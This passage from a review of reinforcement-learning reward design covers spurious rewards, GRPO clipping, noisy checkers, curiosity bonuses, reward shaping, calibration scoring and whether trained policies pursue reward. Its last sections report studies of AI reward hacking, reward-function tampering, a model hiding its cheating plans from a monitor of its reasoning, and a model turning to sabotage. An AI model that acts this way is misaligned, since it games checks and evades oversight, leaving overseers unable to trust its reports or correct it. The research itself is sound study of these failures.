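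To test random rewards without contamination, the researchers generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as sums of fractions and cubes. The answers often had many decimals, so a binary reward would almost always have been 0. They instead used a graded reward that was 1 for an exact answer and fell as the absolute and relative errors grew. If the correct answer were 8,586, a response of 8,585.5 would earn about 0.75. Training on this reward steadily improved Qwen until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded on the 10-step problems.

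This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides whether the model has seen them before.

Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen model did much worse when they wrapped each question in its official chat format. Much of the improvement from training only brought it back to its score without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model's prompt includes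 a few worked examples.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the trained model. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen was trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the text as a whole. They did not run this test with random rewards.

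They then traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20 of the network. Restoring part of these layers to its state before reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on a set of suspect MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the LiveMathBench problems they tested stayed at 70%. The layers therefore seem to matter more for contaminated problems than for maths in general.

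The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers selected suspect problems because the original model got them wrong and the trained model got them right, yet they report that the original model solves 78% of this set. Many of its initial errors may have been bad luck or formatting mistakes. In another test, they weakened the retrieval mechanism only when a detector flagged a problem as probably memorised. This removed only 19 of 128 newly correct answers.

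### Clipping and confidence

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping in GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these updates can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With the usual setting, clipping blocks further increases once the probability is 20% above its starting value, and further decreases once it is 20% below.

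In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. If random updates carry it above 0.6, GRPO's clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. The reverse happens below 0.4, and the two effects balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit can take effect, and it tends to push the probability back up. On average, random rewards should therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this might be recalling answers, as Wu and colleagues believe, or reasoning in computer code, as Shao and colleagues believe.

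Chen and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved with random rewards, and often did better than with clipping on. Even when clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the ordinary part is random while the clipping part is consistent. Random updates partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A consistent part one-seventeenth the size could catch up after about 17², or 289, updates.

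The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. Greater confidence therefore can't be the general explanation for the improvement either. On a harder set of training problems, the same Qwen model's performance fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models improved steadily.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong responses for chance to reward. Their formula for the average harm is

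n(G − n) / G

where n is the number of correct responses in a group of G. For a group of 16, the harm is 4 with 8 correct responses and 1.75 with 14. But it is also 1.75 with only 2 correct responses, and in every case it equals the whole of the useful signal that a perfect checker would have provided. The formula can help explain why training is more stable for strong models, but not why their average accuracy rises.

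They also argue that contamination is not the main cause, because a model from the Llama family improved too. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed around step 150. However, they describe both models it was derived from as contaminated, so this result doesn't settle the matter. A smaller Qwen maths model provides stronger evidence. It was potentially contaminated too but did not make similar gains, so contamination alone does not seem to be enough to produce them.

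### What a model can already reach

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of memorised answers by generating new arithmetic word problems. They compared saved versions of one OLMo model from different points in its original training. The earlier of the two versions discussed below had just finished general training, mostly on web pages. The later one had also been trained on 5 billion tokens from a more selective collection that included material for specific tasks.

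The researchers stored responses from both versions, assigned random rewards to them, and trained each version on the same responses and rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times.

| Version that wrote the responses | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
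| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses. Both learners had the same number of wrong responses rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on a model's "reachability", meaning how far and how easily further training can improve it. They think random updates can bring out an ability the model has but does not yet use reliably.

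The prompt also matters. Another experiment replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the instruction was also removed, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction prompts the model to reason and to state its answer in a particular format, though it contains no answers.

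These best runs exaggerate what random rewards can do, because picking the most accurate of 32 runs requires the correct answers, which the reward did not use. The averages are a fairer guide. Across twelve versions from the last stage of the model's original training, the average change in accuracy from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Reachability is also better at describing which models improve than at explaining how they improve. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may simply learn to produce correct responses more consistently.

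The content of a reward can still matter. When Mao and colleagues trained the version at the end of general training, correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. The results also don't show that a model can learn from surprise alone. A reward set by a coin toss always surprises a learner that expects 0.5, because the reward is always 0.5 higher or lower. But the surprise is just as large after a good response as after a bad one, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already has or from the update rule.

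### Checkers that make mistakes

Most rewards are neither perfect nor random. A program that tests computer code may miss a bug or reject a valid solution. Rad and colleagues describe such a checker by its true-positive rate (TPR), the fraction of correct responses that it rewards, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the fraction of wrong responses that it rewards. The difference is J:

J = TPR − FPR

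If the reward is 1 or 0, the average reward is the true positive rate (TPR) for correct responses and the false positive rate (FPR) for wrong ones. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where J = TPR − FPR. Training favours correct responses when J is positive and wrong ones when J is negative. When J is zero, as with random rewards, only drift remains.

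Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. A checker that rewards 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones gives an average reward of 0.55, with an average advantage of +0.70 for correct responses and −0.70 for wrong ones. A checker that rewards 50% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones gives the same average reward, but the average advantage is −0.10 for correct responses and +0.10 for wrong ones. A designer could not predict from the average reward alone whether training would favor correct or wrong responses.

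Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They added random errors to the results of a program that tested the code. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | J | Accuracy after training |
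|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training changed direction where the theory predicted. The model still learned something from a checker that missed 70% of correct programs, but training with a checker slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. This collapse is surprisingly large for such a small negative J. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer programs, which the training software cut off and marked as wrong, making the real J lower.

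They also claim that errors affect only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Their equations support this, but the experiment stopped after 1,410 updates, when the models trained with noisy checkers were still behind.

With J fixed at 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more damage than missing correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that progress is faster when the checker never misses a correct program. The formula J/σ explains the result better. When most attempts fail, a checker that misses correct programs rarely gives a reward, so the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is small and the gap in advantage is large. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.56 if the checker misses 70% of correct programs and 0.68 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones.

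Real checkers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, whereas the theory assumes their errors are independent. If one kind of wrong program always passes, it gets a higher average reward than a correct program that passes 90% of the time, and training can favour it even though J is positive overall.

### Replaying surprising experiences

Designers of artificial learners also use surprise deliberately. DQN, the Atari-playing program from the previous section, stores its past experiences and keeps learning from random samples of them. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that it should replay surprising experiences more often. In their method, prioritised experience replay, the probability of choosing experience i is

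P(i) = pᵢᶜ / (sum of pᶜ over all stored experiences)

where p is the unsigned TD error when the program last replayed the experience, plus a small constant so that nothing drops out completely. If c is 0, every experience is equally likely. If c is 1, an experience with twice the priority comes up twice as often. The signed error still determines the direction of learning.

Without a correction, sampling replays this way has the same effect as scaling each step by its own surprise. In the theory section, that scaling raised option B's value above its mean reward of 2. Suppose the memory contains two wins of 10 units and eight blanks, and the learned value is 2. The unsigned errors are 8 for a win and 2 for a blank, so with c = 1 and a negligible constant, wins make up half of the replays but only a fifth of the memory.

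To prevent this, the method makes smaller updates for experiences that it replays more often. With full correction, it multiplies each update by 1/(N × P(i)), where N is the number of stored experiences and P(i) is the probability of replaying experience i. Each win then has a weight of 0.4 and each blank a weight of 1.6. The weighted errors are +3.2 and −3.2, which cancel, so the value stays at 2. Surprise then affects which experiences the program replays without changing its target value.

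Schaul and colleagues found that DQN did better with this method than with random replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. They also warned that the TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. An experience can remain surprising because its outcome depends on chance, and the program learns little from replaying it.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Surprise can also be part of the reward itself. This helps when real rewards are so rare that a learner may never find one by accident. Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2017, which works roughly as follows:

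1. A second network predicts what the learner will observe after its next action.
2. The learner acts, and the program measures how wrong the prediction was.
3. The program adds the squared prediction error to any reward from the task, and trains the policy on the total.
4. The second network learns from the new observation, so the same event earns a smaller bonus next time.

The bonus for surprise is the same whether the surprise is good or bad, but the learner is trained on it like any other reward. Once the learner has learned to predict a surprise in a certain place, a visit without one produces a negative prediction error. The bonus resembles the one that Kakade and Dayan proposed to explain why dopamine neurons respond to new objects.

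The method assumes that surprise fades as the learner gains experience. Suppose the bonus is the squared prediction error, which starts at 1 for a new corridor and halves with each visit. After three visits, the bonus is 0.125. But if a television in the room shows 0 or 1 at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the learner watches. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting this bonus forever is worth 2.5 now, while a single task reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.35, so the best policy is to watch the television.

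Burda, Pathak and colleagues tested this in 2018 by placing a television in a virtual maze and letting learners change the channel. The learners' progress towards the goal slowed drastically, although some eventually reached it reliably.

In another 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, which largely avoids the problem. A fixed, random network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the second network's prediction error. Because the numbers depend only on the current observation, not on what comes next, even a randomly chosen channel stops producing a bonus once it is familiar. Random static could still produce one, because no two frames are the same. With this bonus, a program beat average human performance at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare.

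### Surprise bonuses for language models

Runpeng Dai and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *CDE* (2025). They gave the model a bonus for responses to which it had assigned a low probability. In a second version, the bonus depended on how much several estimates of a response's value differed. They added both bonuses to an ordinary reward for correct answers. They report an improvement of about 3 percentage points over standard training on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, or roughly one more problem in a year's set of 30.

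The following invented rewards show how the first kind of bonus can help.

| Response | Reward for correctness | Surprise bonus | Total | Total minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | +0.45 |
| Correct, unusual method | 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 | +0.55 |
| Wrong, usual method | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Wrong, unusual method | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.45 |

Correctness still determines the direction of every update. The bonus makes the model keep more than one way of solving the problem, and it penalizes confident mistakes most.

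If a designer simply added this bonus to the reward in GRPO, it would have a much larger effect in groups where every response is wrong. The rewards in such a group would differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those differences. The model would learn to write unusual responses whether or not they brought it closer to an answer. Strings of random words would be the equivalent of the noisy television, since they are among the least likely things a language model can write.

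Other researchers have instead rewarded models for confidence. Wu and colleagues note reports of large gains from several such methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that improved with random rewards. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on harder and noisier problems, its responses became more uniform without becoming more accurate.

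## How reward design shapes what a trained policy optimises

Suppose a company wants a robot to keep its office tidy. Tidiness is hard to measure, so the robot earns 1 point for each piece of litter it drops in the bin. This reward differs from what the company wants, because a robot could earn points by tipping out the bin and refilling it, without making the office tidier. The trained robot's goal can differ from both. It might work to get litter into bins, to keep the floor clear or to raise its points total. In an office where it can't tip over the bin or reach the points counter, all three goals would lead to the same behaviour.

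Theorists have exact results about when changing the reward changes the best policy, but none about what a trained policy optimises, which researchers still disagree about.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A learner may take a long time to earn its first reward, so designers often add a bonus for progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which bonuses can be added without changing the optimal policy.

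In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) shows how reward design can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle that has to pass through four positions to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point, except the last, which earns 100, so going straight to the goal earns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal before the last one. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it earns more by going back and forth indefinitely than by finishing.

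In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

The safe kind is the shaping bonus from Kakade and Dayan's account of novelty. Its general form is

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where Φ (phi), the potential, is a number that the designer assigns to each situation. Klassen gives the bicycle's four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. With γ = 1, a move forward adds 3 points and a move back takes 3 away.

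| Route | Original reward | With 3 points for each forward move | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour forward and back, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to every route, so it cannot change which one is best. As with novelty, the gains and losses cancel, leaving only the difference between the potentials of the goal and the start. More generally, the bonus lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, the situation's potential, so the actions keep their order.

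The γ in the formula makes the bonuses cancel over a round trip when later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 gives a bonus of 2.7. Moving back one step later gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7, so the round trip earns nothing. Without γ in the formula, the bicycle would gain 0.3 from each round trip.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

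Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each situation, because the learner would then have nothing left to learn about the future. The shaped reward would be r + γV(next) − V(now), which is the TD error. Without the true values, designers use rough estimates, such as the distance to the goal, and Ng and colleagues report that these can greatly shorten learning.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

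Shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, but that policy may not be what the designer wanted. Many language models learn from a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering gives an average reward of p and abstaining gives 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0.

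Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain hallucinations, the confident and plausible false statements that language models make. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model's factual errors begin before reinforcement learning, when the model learns from text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

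The effect could be strong in GRPO, which gives rare successes a large advantage. If a model abstains in 15 of 16 responses and makes one lucky guess, training strongly reinforces the guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions and take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

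which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score when p = 0.6 | Average score when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but this seems to be a mistake, since its formula gives 3.

The argument shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but not how much hallucination would fall if the tests changed. Some training experiments suggest the incentive matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

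*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for wrong answers produces only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered. A model trained with a penalty of 1 should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold that may suit a pub quiz but be too low for a hospital. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can in principle serve both.

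### Adding a graded confidence score

Another approach is to make the model state its confidence and reward it for being realistic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Its reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to judge predictions. A correct answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

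2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. That average is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time receives 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence would average −0.24, while a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues show that some other scoring rules for confidence cause this problem even with the correctness reward included. The logarithmic score does so because its penalties are unbounded. With a 50% chance of being right, a model that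 reports 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is still less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from penalties for wrong answers. Suppose the model's answer counts only when its stated confidence q is at least a threshold t. A right answer then earns 1 − t, and a wrong one loses t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2, half of what Damani and colleagues' reward gives. Their graded score is therefore equivalent to many right-or-wrong tests with different thresholds.

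Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. To make many of the answers uncertain, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibration error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

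| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a separate experiment on maths problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%.

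The model trained on correctness alone seems to have claimed near-certainty almost every time. A model that is always 100% confident and 63.0% accurate has a calibration error of 0.37, which is what the researchers measured. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than before training, but probably because its accuracy had risen closer to its confidence. On the other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, the error grew.

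A separate network that scored the correctness-only model's answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and equally well on maths. Much of the benefit is therefore available without changing the reward, but this requires running a second large model. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors on unfamiliar questions remain high, and that their model can still be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

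### When a tiny change in reward changes the best policy

A reward for correctness alone scores all correct responses equally. Xu (2025) shows in *The Policy Cliff* that such ties make the best policy extremely sensitive to small changes in reward.

Suppose a model can give four correct responses to a question, each with a reward of 1. Choosing each a quarter of the time is one of many optimal policies. If the designer adds 0.001 to the reward for the response with the neatest layout, the only optimal policy is to give that response every time. This moves three-quarters of the probability from the other responses to that one, and a bonus of one millionth would have the same effect.

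The optimal values, by contrast, change only slightly. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, changing rewards by at most 0.001 changes any optimal value by at most 0.01. The optimal policy can still change abruptly because it depends on which action has the highest value, and a small change in values can alter which action that is.

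Xu uses this to explain what he calls the "clever slacker", a model that gives right answers but ignores instructions about length or format. If the reward measures only correctness, the model gets no less reward for ignoring those instructions, or for guessing an answer and then inventing the reasoning. When behaviours are tied in this way, a small bonus for good formatting or a small penalty for length can lead the model to learn the one the designer wants. A small flaw in a reward model, such as slightly higher scores for flattery, can also lead it to learn one the designer doesn't want.

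A common remedy, entropy regularisation, rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. The best policy then chooses each response with a probability proportional to

e^(reward/τ)

where τ, here a temperature, sets how much variety counts. With τ = 0.1, the bonus of 0.001 raises the neatest response's share only from 25% to about 25.2%. The cost is that the policy sometimes gives worse responses on purpose. It would give a response worth 0.9 about 37% as often as one worth 1.

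Xu's theorems compare optimal policies, but real training takes small steps and usually stops before it reaches one. With an ordinary policy gradient, a bonus of 0.001 makes updates so small that the model may hardly change. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which magnifies small differences. If all four responses in a group are correct and only one gets the bonus, the update is about as large as if the bonus were 1. Sudden changes therefore seem more likely with GRPO than with methods that don't rescale rewards.

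### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

Xu assumes that the policy maximises reward. Alex Turner argued against this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy gradient, reward only scales an update to the network. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and Turner argues that these need not have anything to do with reward.

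Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network is processing information about litter and bins, so training strengthens the tendency to find litter and put it away. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes reward, training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one of them.

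The opposing argument is that training should favour agents that care about reward itself. If a robot can earn points by tipping out the bin, one that cares about points will do so, while one that cares only about a tidy office will pass them up. Training on many kinds of task may strengthen this tendency, because "do whatever earns reward" works in all of them while "find litter" works in only one. Turner accepts that broad training could have this effect, though it would equally favour an agent that simply did each rewarded task.

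Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people want other things more. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy typically assume that the learner tries every action, which would soon destroy a real robot. Turner also expects an intelligent robot that wants litter in bins to avoid a button that delivers reward, because pressing it could change what the robot wants.

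The red-object reply is convincing only while reward matches the intended goal. If a robot earns points during training by tipping out the bin, the two no longer match, and training reinforces the behaviour that earns points. Even then, the robot might learn to value filling bins rather than the reward itself.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "goal". *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning. Reward is clearly a measure of success, but Turner denies that it must also be something the agent acts to bring about. The difference is easiest to see in a program that stops learning after training, because it continues to act without reward. The two are harder to separate in people, who keep learning while they act.

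### Evidence from reward hacking

Language models often reward-hack, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. In a later essay, TurnTrout argues that this does not refute his view, because a model can exploit a badly specified task without caring about the reward signal. A model that altered the program that calculates its reward would be stronger evidence against his view.

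Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards a chance to edit Claude's own reward function. By Turner's figures, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to tamper with rewards, but weaker evidence against pursuing reward in general, because a model could choose whatever it expects to score well without touching the reward function. Turner agrees that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even if a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", that sentence may just mean that X is a good way to do the task.

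In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often described its plans to cheat in its written reasoning. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to hide them and continued to cheat. Xu treats this as an example of his theory, since the new reward still favoured cheating as long as the model concealed it. The result supports the view that training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the score itself or only trying to pass the tests.

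Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users in other situations, though training had not rewarded either behaviour. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. Similar rewards for similar cheating therefore led to very different policies, which supports Turner's claim that reward alone does not determine what a model comes to pursue.

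Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that a policy could not seek reward early in training because it would not yet have learned a concept of reward. Language models are pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

He still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal directly. This test is demanding, because a model that pursued reward half the time, or pursued it without tampering with the signal, would not meet it.

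### Value signals inside language models

Looking inside a model might provide evidence that its behaviour can't provide. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for "dopamine neurons", a small set of units whose activity encodes temporal-difference (TD) errors while the model solves a problem.

The researchers have the model finish a response several times from the end of each paragraph, and use the average reward as the value at that point. If 40% of the attempts succeed after one paragraph and 90% after the next, the TD error is +0.5. If a mistake then reduces the success rate to 30%, the TD error is −0.6. They train a probe, a small program, to predict these TD errors from the model's internal activity.

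The probe's target is signed and graded, but the researchers train the probe only on errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, so it provides less evidence about whether the units distinguish small errors. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to alter the activity and see what changes.

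*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B solved simple reinforcement-learning problems presented in its prompt. The researchers used a second network to break down the model's internal activity into separate features, and found some that closely matched graded temporal-difference errors. Altering these features disrupted the model's later estimates of value, which is good evidence that the model used them.

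These errors concern the task in the prompt and are not the signal that trained the network. According to the researchers, they appeared in a model that had learned only to predict text. They also don't reveal what the model pursues, since a model could estimate reward without seeking it. To connect such signals to the dispute over Turner's claim, researchers could give a model a choice between reward and a finished task, then test whether changing its internal value signal changes its choice.
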